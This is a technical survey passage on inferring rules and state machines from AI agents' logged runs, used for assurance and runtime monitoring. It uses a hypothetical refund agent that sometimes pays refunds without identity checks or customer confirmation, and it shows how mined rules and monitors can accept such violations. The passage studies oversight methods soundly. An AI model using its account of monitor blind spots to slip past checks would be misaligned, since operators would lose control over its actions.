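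Lo and colleagues count support by runs but confidence by occurrences, and the unit chosen can greatly change a rule's confidence. Suppose eight runs each contain one refund after an identity check, and a ninth contains twelve refunds with no check. The rule that an identity check must precede every refund then has a confidence of 8/9 (0.89) if we count runs, but 8/20 (0.40) if we count refunds. The second figure better reflects how much money was refunded without a check. But a single omission caused all twelve failures, so they are not twelve independent pieces of evidence about the agent.

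### Declare constraints

Process mining, the study of event logs from business processes, has a matching method. Its language Declare, which Elkoussy and Perez name as the motivation for their own rule language for agents, is a set of named templates with meanings in LTLf. Chiariello, in *Learning Temporal Properties from Event Logs via Sequential Analysis*, lists five of them:

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
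|---|---|---|
| Precedence(e, a) | (¬a) W e | No a before e |
| Response(a, b) | G(a → F b) | A b follows every a |
| RespondedExistence(a, e) | F a → F e | If a occurs, e occurs too, before or after it |
| AlternateResponse(b, c) | G(b → X(¬b U c)) | After each b, a c comes before the next b |
| ExclusiveChoice(c, d) | F(c ∨ d) ∧ ¬(F c ∧ F d) | Exactly one of c and d occurs |

To discover a Declare model, we fill the templates, count how often each rule holds, and keep the rules that pass, as in the mining above. However, using more templates can make the result less clear. In the refund log, Precedence(V, R) and RespondedExistence(R, V) both hold in 7 of the 8 refund runs. They differ only if an agent pays first and checks the identity afterward. The company would care very much about that difference, but no run in the log contains this case.

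Chiariello replaces the fixed threshold with a sequential test, a method from quality control. The analyst chooses a tolerable violation rate p₀, an intolerable rate p₁, and the accepted risks α of rejecting a good rule and β of accepting a bad one. The test reads the runs one at a time and adds up the defects. After n runs, it accepts the rule if the total is at most mn + c_A, rejects it if the total is at least mn + c_R, and otherwise reads another run. With D = ln(p₁/p₀) − ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), the constants are

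m = ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) / D,  c_A = ln(β/(1 − α)) / D,  c_R = ln((1 − β)/α) / D.

With p₀ = 5%, p₁ = 25% and α = β = 5%, m is 0.13, c_A is −1.6 and c_R is 1.6, and a rule with no violations passes after 13 runs. The log has eight refund runs. After all eight, the test would still be inconclusive for "no R before V", "no R before C", "no R before L" and "an N follows every R". Reporting this is more honest than ranking the rules, but the test must still count only the runs with refunds. The other runs cannot violate these rules, so including them would push the test towards accepting vacuous rules.

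Chiariello counts defects as the smallest number of event additions or deletions that would make the run satisfy the rule. He demonstrated the method on 100 artificial runs, half of which broke at least one of five constraints, and set the constants directly at m = 1, c_A = −8 and c_R = 8. These values are very lenient, because after 100 runs the test still accepts a rule with 92 defects. The precedence constraint had only 31, one in each of the 31 runs that broke it. For an identity check, the constants would have to be based on a violation rate that the company can tolerate.

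### Keeping the frequency as part of the rule

Instead of discarding a rule that holds too rarely, a miner can keep it and attach the observed frequency as a probability. "No R before C" would then stay in the results with a probability of 0.75. Paduraru, Macovei and Stefanescu (2026) apply probabilistic rules to agents in *Trace-to-Logic Assurance for Agentic AI*, mining them from message-action traces.

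Two of the three researchers also contributed to *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026), a paper at the same conference that describes such traces in detail. The record for each step includes which agent acted, in what role, what it did and what came back. It also links claims to their evidence and lists the rules that the step broke. People write these rules by filling in templates instead of mining them. The paper proposes measurements but doesn't report an experiment.

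One of these templates requires a verification within the last h steps before any action with outside effects. It is stricter than a precedence rule, which a single early check satisfies, but it adds another blank to fill, the window h. In the refund log, the rule has a confidence of 7/8 with h = 3. With h = 2, only runs 8 and 9 pass, and both skipped the customer's confirmation. The five proper runs fail because the confirmation pushes the identity check one step further back.

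A probability describes the agent better than a yes or no. But a guardrail has to either allow or block each refund, and a probability of 0.75 does not determine which it should do.

### What eight clean runs show

For rates such as the share of runs that break a rule, Paduraru and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval, and the miners above would benefit from the same advice. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p each time its condition arises. The chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

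p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 8 this limit is 31%, so the perfect scores of "no R before L" and "an N follows every R" are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that would break either rule in almost a third of its refunds. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If there is one violation, reaching the 1% limit takes 473 runs.

Only runs in which the rule's condition arises count towards these numbers. If 80% of sessions contain a refund, collecting 299 runs with a refund takes about 374 sessions. If the agent deletes an account in 2% of sessions, collecting 299 runs with a deletion takes about 15,000 sessions.

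The runs must also be independent. Running ten requests thirty times each gives 300 runs, which are good evidence about those ten requests but weak evidence about any others.

The same arithmetic makes the threshold of 0.85 look arbitrary. The counts for the two intended rules differ by a single run. The exact 95% interval for the agent's true compliance is 47% to nearly 100% for the identity rule and 35% to 97% for the confirmation rule, so eight refunds are too few to show that the agent follows one more reliably than the other. If the agent really obtains confirmation before 75% of its refunds, another eight refunds would have a 37% chance of showing a confidence of at least 0.85, and whether the miner reports the rule would depend mostly on which week the log came from.

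### Chance findings among many candidates

Lemieux and colleagues note that a template with M blanks has about N^M candidates when there are N event names. If the template has two blanks that must be filled with different events, it has exactly N(N − 1) candidates, which is 20 for the refund log's five event names and 1,722 for 42 names. With three different events, 42 names give 68,880 candidates.

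Some candidates will pass by luck. If every event occurs once in each of eight runs, in random order, the chance that x comes before y in all eight is 1/256. Among 20 candidates, the expected number of such accidental rules is 0.08, so the miner will probably find none. Among 1,722 candidates, it is 6.7. A threshold of 0.85 allows one exception in eight runs, which raises the expected number among the 1,722 to about 60.

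More runs quickly eliminate accidental rules of this kind. With 16 runs, the expected number of accidental rules without an exception falls below 0.05 even for 42 events. But real agents don't order their events at random, and orders that they usually follow are harder to eliminate. An order that the agent keeps 90% of the time has a 43% chance of showing no exception in eight runs.

A simple correction is to divide the accepted 5% error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each rule the miner reports then needs 597 clean runs for us to claim at 95% confidence that every reported rule has a violation rate below 1%. With 1,722 candidates, each needs 1,040. The number of runs needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidates, but few logs contain a thousand runs for each condition.

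A narrower question requires fewer runs. Texada lets the user fix one of the blanks, so an analyst who only wants to know what comes before a refund can set y to R in (¬y) W x. With 42 events, this leaves 41 candidates, and the same claim needs 668 clean refund runs.

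## Inferring a state machine from unlabelled runs

A template miner can only find rules whose form someone chose in advance. Other miners need no templates and build a single state machine from the whole log. A state machine consists of states and the transitions between them, and each transition is marked with an event name. The machine accepts a run if the run's events, in order, match a path of transitions from the start state. It acts as one large rule about which runs are normal. If the log has no labels, the miner treats every run as an example the machine should accept.

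### Prefix trees and merging

Most of these miners first store the log as a prefix tree. The root is the start of a session, and every other node is one distinct opening of a run, so two runs share nodes for as long as their events agree. The refund log gives the following tree, with the number of runs that pass through each node in brackets:

```
start ┬ V (9) ─ L (9) ┬ C (5) ─ R (5) ─ N (5)
      │               ├ R (2) ─ N (2)
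      │               └ N (2)
      └ L (1) ─ C (1) ─ R (1) ─ N (1)
```

The tree has 13 nodes and accepts only the logged runs and their prefixes. It would reject a valid refund session in which the agent looked up two orders instead of one.

The miner merges states to generalise beyond the log. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) defines a merge as replacing two states with one that has all the incoming and outgoing transitions of both. Any path into one of the old states can then continue along any path out of the other, so the machine may accept sequences that no run contained. Merging never removes a path, so it can only make the machine more permissive. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) points out that many later miners keep the tree and change only the criterion for merging.

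### The k-tails criterion

*On the Synthesis of Finite-State Machines from Samples of Their Behavior* (Biermann and Feldman, 1972) introduced k-tails, the classic criterion for merging nodes. Two nodes merge if the log shows the same continuations after both, up to k events ahead. The reasoning is that two points with the same near future probably represent the same situation. The user picks k, and a larger k gives a larger machine that follows the log more closely.

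With k = 1, the refund log gives seven states. The three R nodes merge because N follows each of them, the two C nodes merge because R follows both, and the four N nodes merge because nothing follows them. The two L nodes stay separate because C, R and N all follow V L in the log, but only C follows an L at the start. The resulting machine accepts the four complete sequences in the log and no others, and a larger k does not change it.

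This separation of the L nodes is fragile. If the log also contained the sessions L R N and L N, both L nodes would have the same continuations and k-tails would merge them for any k. The machine would no longer distinguish sessions with an identity check from those without one. The predicate trees of Koohestani and colleagues lose the check in the same way, because they also group situations by what follows.

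*Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces* (2020) gives an example of the harm a small k can do. From two runs of an online shop, k-tails with k = 1 built a machine that accepted a sequence in which a regular customer logs in, orders and has the goods shipped without paying. Neither run contained this sequence. Raising k to 2 prevented some of the merges, but the machine still accepted sequences that should not occur.

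### The Alergia criterion

Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, compares how often each event follows. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used it for their hacking agent. Suppose the runs visit two nodes n₁ and n₂ times, and a certain event follows on f₁ and f₂ of those visits. Alergia keeps the nodes apart if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/ε)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

for any next event, and it repeats the test on the nodes further along. The user sets ε, and a lower value leads to more merging. In the Markov-chain version of the algorithm, each state carries one event name, so only nodes with the same last event can merge.

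In the refund log, C follows on five of nine visits to one L node and on the only visit to the other, a difference of 0.44. With ε = 0.005, the right-hand side is 2.31. Two shares can differ by at most 1, so the nodes merge. Every other pair of nodes with the same event name also merges, which leaves six states. The log would need to be about 27 times as long, in the same proportions, for the test to separate the two L nodes.

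Alergia merges these nodes because there is too little evidence that they differ, so the machine tends to gain states as the log grows. The machine also assigns probabilities to sequences that never occurred. For example, the six-state machine gives L R N, a refund with neither a check nor a confirmation, a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 2%.

### Why the log cannot decide how far to generalise

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that positive examples alone are not enough to find the right state machine. In his setting, a learner receives examples from an unknown set of sequences, one at a time, and may revise its guess after each. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the correct guess and keeps it. No learner can succeed on every possible set if the possibilities include all finite sets and at least one infinite set, and state machines can describe all finite sets and some infinite ones.

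Suppose every logged run contains at most three order lookups. The true limit might be three, or there might be no limit. A learner that always outputs the highest number seen so far will never settle on an answer if there is no limit. A learner that at some point outputs "no limit" will be wrong if the limit is three, and later runs can't correct it because they all fit "no limit" too. A single run with four lookups, labelled as forbidden, would rule out "no limit".

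*Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples* (Göbl, 2023) describes the resulting range of candidates, from a rule that accepts everything to one that accepts only the given runs. Both extremes fit the log perfectly, so the miner's designer or user must choose a point between them, by setting k or ε or by fixing a merging criterion in advance.

A correct finite machine may not exist. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* that a finite state machine can describe the possible runs of an agent with bounded memory. Their proof does not cover an agent that can read and write without limit.

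### One state per event name

Cho and colleagues chose a very simple criterion in *Automata from Agent Traces*, published in August 2026. Their construction has four steps:

1. Convert the messages to event names and build the prefix tree, with a count on each transition.
2. Merge all nodes that the same event leads to. This leaves one state per event name, plus the start state.
3. Add up the counts of transitions that now coincide.
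4. Delete every transition whose total count is one, unless it is the only transition leaving its state.

The result is a directly-follows automaton, in which a transition from A to B means that B came right after A somewhere in the log. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that process mining has long used the same structure. A June 2026 article by Cho and colleagues describes a stricter merge, which joins two nodes only if their entire futures match. On the refund log, this merge would give seven states instead of six. Cho and colleagues report state counts that fit the August description.

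Under their size theorem, a machine inferred from an alphabet of n event names has exactly n + 1 states. The machines they built have 7 to 43 states because the alphabets have 6 to 42 names. A small machine is therefore no evidence that the agent behaves simply. The researchers report that five random splits of the data gave identical state counts, but the theorem guarantees this whenever each training set contains every event name.

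A second result estimates how many runs the miner needs. Let r be the number of transitions that the agent can make, p the smallest probability that any one of them appears in a run, and δ the accepted risk of missing at least one. The chance that N independent runs all miss a given transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). The chance of missing at least one of the r transitions is then at most r·e^(−Np), and this is no greater than δ if

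N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

For the coding agent SWE-agent, r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 give N ≈ 693 runs. The researchers built SWE-agent's state machine from 1,600 runs, which is above this bound. The refund agent has eight transitions, the rarest of which occurs in 10% of runs. At the same δ, the bound is 51 runs, so the log of ten runs is too short.

The proof only ensures that each transition appears at least once, but step 4 deletes most transitions that appear exactly once. If we require each transition to appear at least twice, and assume that no run contains a rare one more than once, the SWE-agent figure rises to 922, and the log is still long enough. However, p is assumed, and the bound gives no guarantee for a shortcut that the agent takes in one run out of a thousand.

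This guarantee is consistent with Gold's theorem because the set of candidates is much smaller. With n event names there are n² + n possible transitions, each either present or absent, so the number of directly-follows automata is finite and positive examples are enough to settle on one. However, these automata cannot express rules that depend on more than the last event. Cho and colleagues say that they recover the automaton of the observed transitions, not the process that generated them.

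### The ten refund runs

The refund log gives a machine with six states, start, V, L, C, R and N, and these transitions:

| From | Next event, with count |
|---|---|
| start | V (9), L (1) |
| V | L (9) |
| L | C (6), R (2), N (2) |
| C | R (6) |
| R | N (8) |

The filter in step 4 deletes the transition from start to L, which only run 7 used. Replay fitness is the share of a run's events that the machine can follow. Run 7 is L C R N, and the start state now has no transition for any of these events, so the run's fitness is 0. The other nine runs score 1.0, including runs 8 and 9, in which the agent paid without the customer's confirmation.

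Run 7, which lacks the identity check, scores below 1.0 only because its opening occurred once and the filter removed it. If one more session had begun with L, the transition would have stayed and run 7 would also score 1.0. In a log of 100 runs with the same proportions, the transition would occur 10 times. The filter works on absolute counts, so a violation the agent commits at a steady rate becomes part of the machine once the log is long enough.

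Without the filter, the machine accepts all ten runs and also two complete sequences that never occurred, L N and L R N. L R N breaks both of the company's rules. The machine accepts it by combining the start of run 7 with the step from L to R in runs 8 and 9. In those two runs, the agent checked the customer's identity before looking up the order, but the state L records only that the last event was a lookup.

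Both results occur because a state records only the last event, so replay checks a run one adjacent pair at a time. Run 7 contains one pair that the filter deleted, while every pair in runs 8 and 9 occurred at least twice. Each pair in L R N also occurred somewhere in the log, though never in the same run.

The two intended rules fail for different reasons. Enforcing "no R before V" requires a record of whether V has happened, because a lookup or a confirmation usually comes between the check and the refund. A machine with one state per event name can't keep that record. The filtered machine satisfies the rule only because every path in it happens to begin with V. This kind of machine could enforce "no R before C" by allowing R only right after C. The mined machine doesn't, because the agent skipped the confirmation twice and the miner treated those runs as normal.

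We can also remove one event from the proper run V L C R N and replay the rest on the filtered machine. The machine rejects V C R N, which skips the order lookup, because C never came right after V in the log. It accepts V L R N, which skips the confirmation. Both results are wrong, because the company required the confirmation but not the lookup.

### Replay on real agents' runs

Cho and colleagues tested their method on twelve public datasets with 184 to 8,337 runs each, from agents that write code, browse the web, operate desktops and phones, or serve customers. They built each state machine from 80% of the runs and replayed the remaining 20% on it. Fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset, and building a machine took at most 110 milliseconds in the cases they timed.

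The table compares the number of states on five datasets, with fitness on the held-out runs in brackets. WebArena consists of web tasks.

| Dataset | One state per event name | Alergia | k-tails, k = 1 | k-tails, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 18 (1.000) | 23 (0.999) | 38 (0.973) | 732 (0.773) |
| τ²-bench retail | 19 (1.000) | 25 (1.000) | 47 (0.997) | 875 (0.888) |
| τ²-bench telecom | 43 (1.000) | 75 (0.999) | 211 (0.930) | timed out |
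| SWE-agent | 25 (0.999) | 35 (0.999) | 75 (0.996) | 333 (0.971) |
| WebArena | 25 (1.000) | 149 (1.000) | 25 (1.000) | 164 (1.000) |

The low values for k = 2 show that a machine can follow its training runs too closely and then reject ordinary new ones. But high fitness alone proves little, because a machine that accepts everything has perfect fitness. EDSM, a merging algorithm designed for logs with both positive and negative examples, had only positive ones here, so it merged every node into a single state and scored 1.000.

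Cho and colleagues therefore also measured what their machines reject. On the datasets they checked, the machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real runs with their events shuffled. These tests are easy, because shuffling changes nearly every adjacent pair of events. Deleting a single event is more like an agent skipping a step, and the machines accepted 20% of the runs altered this way on τ²-bench retail, 23% on airline and 39% on telecom. Some of the deleted events may not have been required, so these percentages are not rates of missed violations.

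When the true specification is known, we can measure directly how much a mined machine over-generalises. Lo and Khoo did this in *Software Specification Discovery* for a program that stores versions of files on a server. They tested sk-strings, the learning algorithm that Ammons and colleagues had used. The mined machine accepted every sequence that the true protocol allows, but only 22.5% of the sequences it could generate were correct. Filtering out runs that looked erroneous and learning from groups of similar runs raised this share to 48.4%.

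The four models behind the τ²-bench runs were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The single machine with a fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs was built from the runs of all four, and the transitions they share are not necessarily desirable. Building the machine from one model's runs and replaying another's is a harder test. Average fitness in this test was 0.962 on airline, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom, so each model also made some transitions that another had not.

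### Predicting which runs fail

Fitness did not help Cho and colleagues predict which runs would fail at their task. They measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Fitness scored about 0.50, the same as guessing. Successful and failed runs both replayed almost perfectly. On τ²-bench, machines built separately from the successes and from the failures even had the same structure, so the two groups differed only in how often they used each transition.

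The researchers therefore used the transition probabilities. If an event has probability P in the current state, its surprise is −log₂ P bits. They calculated five features for each run, including the average surprise, the largest surprise, and the change in surprise from the first half of the run to the second. They added features for each state, such as error rates and message lengths, and trained a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures. Its AUROC was highest on τ²-bench telecom, at 0.941. It was 0.779 on retail and 0.894 on ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels.

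The classifier behind these scores used errors and message lengths as well as the order of events. In a simpler comparison on SWE-agent, features based on the machine's states reached 0.813, compared with 0.793 for event counts, adjacent pairs and summary statistics of the sequence, which do not use the machine. One strong sign of success was whether the agent submitted its work. Cho and colleagues report that 94.8% of successful runs reached the submission state, compared with 55.7% of failed ones.

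In the unfiltered machine for the refund log, C follows L with probability 0.6, and R and N each follow it with probability 0.2. The largest surprise is 0.7 bits in the five proper refund runs, 3.3 bits in run 7, and 2.3 bits in runs 8 and 9. Ranking the runs by this number separates the three that break a rule from the other seven with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for fitness. But runs 5 and 10, which ended properly without a refund, also reach 2.3 bits. Surprise measures how rare a step is, so a violation that the agent commits in most runs would score low.

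A state machine inferred from an agent's runs can help predict the agent's next step. Cho and colleagues measured uncertainty about the next event across five datasets. It averaged 2.44 bits given only how common each event is, and 0.93 bits given the machine's current state as well. They also had GPT-4.1-mini predict the next event from the run so far. On τ²-bench retail, its accuracy was 27.6% with the run alone and 65.1% when the prompt also included the machine's transition probabilities and the most common continuations.

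The researchers also simulated a monitor that flags runs while they are in progress. Its two rules check how much the agent loops and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, 85.9% of the flagged runs failed, and the monitor caught 95.5% of all failures. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.904. However, 84.3% of all SWE-agent runs fail, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.914. Unlike flagging every run, the monitor lets some successful runs continue, but it selects failures barely better than chance.

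A stricter threshold gave no false alarms on SWE-agent but caught only 11.3% of failures. With its normal rules, the monitor was more useful on τ²-bench airline, where failures were 1.27 times as common among flagged runs as among all runs. On τ²-bench retail, the dataset most like the refund log, the ratio was 0.95, so flagged runs failed slightly less often than average.

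## Finding a rule that separates good runs from bad ones

If someone labels each run good or bad, the miner no longer has to treat frequent violations as normal. It can search for a separating formula, which is true of every good run and false of every bad one. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as finding an LTLf formula φ of minimal size that separates two finite, disjoint sets of runs, P (good) and N (bad). Size counts the event names and operators in the formula, so (¬R) W C has size 4.

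The problem would be trivial if the formula didn't have to be small. Neider and Gavran (2018) show in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* that we can always separate the runs by describing the first event at which each good run differs from each bad one and joining the descriptions with "and" and "or". For the refund log, with only runs 8 and 9 labelled bad, this could give L ∨ XXC ∨ XXN, which means that the first event is a lookup, or the third is a confirmation or a note. This formula separates the good runs from the bad ones, but it only lists features the good runs happened to have.

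### Rules that fit the refund log equally well

Suppose the company labels runs by complaints, so runs 8 and 9 are bad and the other eight are good. "No R before V" is then out, because run 7 breaks it and counts as good. "No R before C" separates the runs. So do several other formulas, and they disagree about runs that the log does not contain:

| Formula | Size | V L N R | V L C L R | V L R C N |
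|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬R) W C: no refund before a confirmation | 4 | forbids | allows | forbids |
| F R → F C: a run with a refund also has a confirmation | 5 | forbids | allows | allows |
| XXR → L: if the third event is a refund, the first is a lookup | 5 | allows | allows | forbids |
| G(L → ¬XR): no refund directly after a lookup | 6 | allows | forbids | forbids |

In V L N R, the agent sends the note and then pays the refund without any confirmation. In V L C L R, the customer confirms, the agent looks at the order again, and then pays the refund. The company's rule forbids the first run and allows the second, while "no refund directly after a lookup" allows the first and forbids the second. Someone could show both runs to a reviewer and ask which is acceptable. More runs like the existing ten would not help, since the log has only four distinct sequences and only one is bad.

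The smallest formula is the right one here, but that depends on which operators are allowed. Neider and Gavran's list includes U but not W, although they say that adding W is easy. Without W, the shortest way to write the company's rule is ¬((¬C) U R), which has size 5. Two other formulas of that size, F R → F C and XXR → L, also separate the runs, and no smaller formula does. XXR → L lets the agent pay at the third step only if it skipped the identity check at the first. Neider and Gavran state no preference among formulas of the same minimal size, so their method could return any of the three.

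### Searching with a solver

Neider and Gavran turn the search into a series of yes-or-no questions for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a propositional formula true. For each size n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, their method:

1. Creates n numbered nodes for the parts of an unknown LTL formula. One set of variables records which event name or operator sits at each node, and two others record its left and right children.
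2. Adds constraints so that the nodes form a proper formula. Each node has exactly one label, children have lower numbers than their parents, and node 1 is an event name.
3. Adds constraints so that the whole formula is true of every good run and false of every bad run.
4. Asks the solver for an assignment. If there is one, it spells out a separating formula of size n. If there is none, no such formula exists and the method goes on to n + 1.

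For ¬((¬C) U R), node 1 is C, node 2 is "not node 1", node 3 is R, node 4 is "node 2 until node 3", and node 5 is "not node 4". The method counts a repeated part only once, but this formula has none. The method needs no templates, and the first formula it finds is guaranteed to be a smallest one. The user can then ask for other formulas that fit. This may be the most useful feature for an agent's log, because the alternatives show how much the labels leave undecided.

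Raha, Roy and colleagues (2022) note in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* that the number of formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each added symbol, so searching for larger formulas quickly becomes slow. Finding a smallest separating formula is also NP-hard, even for small parts of the logic, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every input. Neider and Gavran therefore offer a second method, which applies the solver to small subsets of the runs and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. This method handles hundreds of runs but no longer guarantees the smallest formula.

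### Faster searches and what they leave out

Raha and colleagues' tool Scarlet first searches a narrower class, which they call directed formulas. These fix the order of events, as in F(o ∧ FXc), which means "the robot visits the office and later the container". For each formula and run, Scarlet stores the positions at which the formula can be completed, so it can extend the formula by one event without rereading the run. It also searches with the good and bad runs swapped and negates the formulas it finds, which yields rules about what must never happen.

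Scarlet then joins promising formulas with "and" and "or". It scores each formula by the number of runs it classifies correctly, divided by one plus the square root of its size, and combines the five best with the rest until one separates the good runs from the bad. Suppose one bad run visits the container before the office and two others cross a wet area. The directed formula excludes the first run, and G(¬w), which means "never cross a wet area", excludes the other two. Joining them with "and" separates the good runs from all three bad ones. Scarlet keeps looking for smaller formulas after it finds the first one that works, so a user who stops it early usually still gets an answer.

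The researchers tested Scarlet on 256 artificial samples of 50 to 2,000 runs, with a limit of 15 minutes per sample. Scarlet ran out of time on 13 samples, and Neider and Gavran's tool ran out on 85. On the 170 samples that all the compared tools solved with small formulas, Scarlet's formula was larger than the others' in 20 cases and the same size in the rest.

Scarlet's class of formulas has no "until" of either kind. It can express "no refund directly after a lookup", since this is the negation of F(L ∧ XR), but it has no general way to express "no R before C". On the refund log, Scarlet would have to separate the runs with some other rule. Precedence rules are among the most common requirements on agents, so this is a serious limitation, and the timing results do not show it.

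Bathie and colleagues' tool Bolt searches formulas from the whole logic up to a fixed size, since going much beyond size 8 is impractical. It stores the truth of a formula at each position of a run as a string of bits, so it can evaluate each new formula with a few bit operations. For the run V L R N, R is 0010. XR is the same string shifted left, 0100. L is also 0100, so L ∧ XR is 0100, F(L ∧ XR) is 1100, and its negation is 0011. The first bit is 0, so the rule against refunds directly after a lookup is false for this run.

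If two formulas have the same bits on every run, Bolt keeps only one of them. On the refund log, ¬((¬C) U R) and F R → F C agree at every position of all ten runs, so Bolt would discard one. The two differ on V L R C N, where the agent pays first and asks afterward. Discarding formulas this way makes sense for speed, but a person who wants to see the alternatives needs the discarded ones.

When no formula up to the size limit separates the runs, Bolt stops adding temporal operators and only combines the stored formulas with "and" and "or". Bathie and colleagues call this task Boolean set cover. A solution exists exactly when, for each pair of a good run and a bad run, some stored formula is true of the good one and false of the bad one. Finding the smallest solution is NP-complete, so Bolt builds up combinations and keeps only a fixed number of the best at each size. If that fails, it splits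 the larger set of runs in half, solves each half, and joins the answers. This always finds a separating formula if the stored formulas allow one, though it may not be the smallest.

On 15,595 benchmark tasks with a 60-second limit, Bolt solved 14,374 and Scarlet 11,468. Bolt's formulas were also somewhat smaller on average. Bolt did worse on one family of tasks, in which the target only requires several events to occur, in any order. An algorithm that runs on a graphics processor could handle 11,038 of the tasks and solved slightly more of those than Bolt did.

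The benchmark runs mostly come from known formulas, so the labels are correct by construction and some formula is certain to fit. Each run has at most 64 positions, and each label has at most 100 runs. Many agent logs are no larger, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle to finding good rules. Splitting the runs also has a drawback here, because a formula combined from answers for separate halves may describe two coincidences in the log instead of one requirement.

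### When some labels are wrong

No rule can separate the runs exactly if two runs with the same events have different labels, as runs 8 and 9 would if only one of the two customers had complained. Outcome labels for agents will often conflict like this, because the outcome also depends on the customer.

One remedy is to let the formula misclassify some runs. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) defines the relaxed problem as finding a formula that classifies at least a share 1 − κ of the runs correctly, for a given tolerance κ between 0 and 1. The main method replaces the SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy all the hard constraints and as many of the soft ones as it can (see the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, 2025). The natural choice is to make the constraints on the formula's structure hard and those on each run's label soft. *Learning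 Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) reports that this method works efficiently on noisy samples, whereas an earlier decision-tree method often ran out of time when 5% of the labels were wrong.

The tolerance is risky on a small log. With κ = 0.2, the solver may misclassify two of the ten refund runs. The formula F N, "the agent eventually sends a note", is true of all ten runs, so it can't separate good runs from bad ones, but it passes because it is wrong only about runs 8 and 9. With κ = 0.1 and no W, the smallest formula is ¬XXR, "the third event is not a refund", which has size 4 and gets only run 7 wrong. Run 7's label is correct if complaints are the criterion, but the solver misclassifies the run because that makes the formula one symbol shorter.

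Raha and colleagues sketch the same extension for Scarlet, with separate error limits for good and bad runs, but they don't test it. Separate limits would rule out F N, which misclassifies every bad run. This matters whenever bad runs are rare, because if 3% of an agent's runs are bad, a formula that accepts every run classifies 97% of them correctly.

### Outcome-guided rules from business processes

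Process mining has a less strict approach that allows the same sequence of events to appear among both good and bad runs. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (Norouzifar and van der Aalst, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse where workers pick items (p), assemble the package (a) and print the label (l). A run is good if the order arrives on time. Runs that start with p are always good and runs that start with l are always bad, but the sequences a p l and a l p occur 50 times among the good runs and 50 times among the bad, so no formula separates the two logs. The rule that neither a nor l comes before p still covers two thirds of the good runs and none of the bad ones.

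Their method finds such partial rules in four steps:

1. It checks Declare constraints on every run and records whether each is satisfied, violated or vacuous.
2. It trains many decision trees to predict the label from these results. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf becomes a candidate rule.
3. It fits a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and keeps the candidates with the largest remaining weights.
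4. It groups rules that apply to nearly the same runs, takes the strongest from each group, and mines a separate process model from the runs that satisfy it.

The researchers tried the method on three real logs, two from a series of process-mining challenges and one from hospital billing. The classifier correctly classified 74%, 83% and 95% of held-out runs. However, they labelled each case by its duration. In one challenge log "desirable" meant 4 to 28 days, and in the other it meant more than 28 days.

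The billing log gave the most accurate classifier, and its strongest rule marks a case as undesirable if it ends with the event NEW. That event ended 89% of the cases that took less than a day and practically none of the longer ones. The rule describes short cases well, but nobody would tell the billing department to avoid them on that basis. High accuracy shows that a rule matches the label, but the rule is worth enforcing only if the label measures something people want.

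A large weight can also mislead. In one log, two rules that applied to similar runs received large weights with opposite signs, and Norouzifar and van der Aalst advise caution in such cases. An analyst who read only the top rule would have misjudged whether those runs were mostly good or bad.

### Rules about probabilities

All the methods so far judge one run at a time. But a run in which the agent fails to ask for confirmation could come from an agent that asks in 99% of its sessions or from one that asks in 70%, and the operator may care which. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning rules of the form P>p[φ], which means "a run satisfies φ with probability greater than p". The method learns from Markov chains, each of which describes one system's behaviour and is labelled good or bad.

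The tool, PriTL, lists LTL formulas in order of increasing size. For each formula φ, a model checker calculates the probability of φ in every chain. Let a be the lowest of these probabilities among the good chains and b the highest among the bad ones. If a − b exceeds a small tolerance δ, which the researchers set at 0.05, PriTL returns P>p[φ] with p = (a + b)/2. If no single formula works, PriTL combines several formulas with "and" and "or", much as Scarlet does.

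For agents, each chain could represent one version, meaning a particular model with a particular prompt. Suppose two acceptable versions obtain confirmation before any refund in 98% and 95% of sessions, and two unacceptable versions do so in 80% and 70%. PriTL would then return P>0.875[(¬R) W C]. This rule would accept a new version that skips the confirmation in 12% of sessions. The threshold 0.875 is only the midpoint between 95% and 80%, so the company would have to replace it with the lowest rate it can accept.

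Someone must also build the chains first, and PriTL treats the probabilities in them as exact. The six-state chain from the refund log, with one state per event name, gives "no R before C" a probability of 0.80, which matches the log. It gives "no R before V" 0.92, although the true share is 0.90, because the merged lookup state lets a session that began without a check end without a refund. Sampling error matters more, because if two versions both follow a rule in 90% of sessions and we log 100 sessions of each, their measured rates will differ by more than 0.05 about one time in five.

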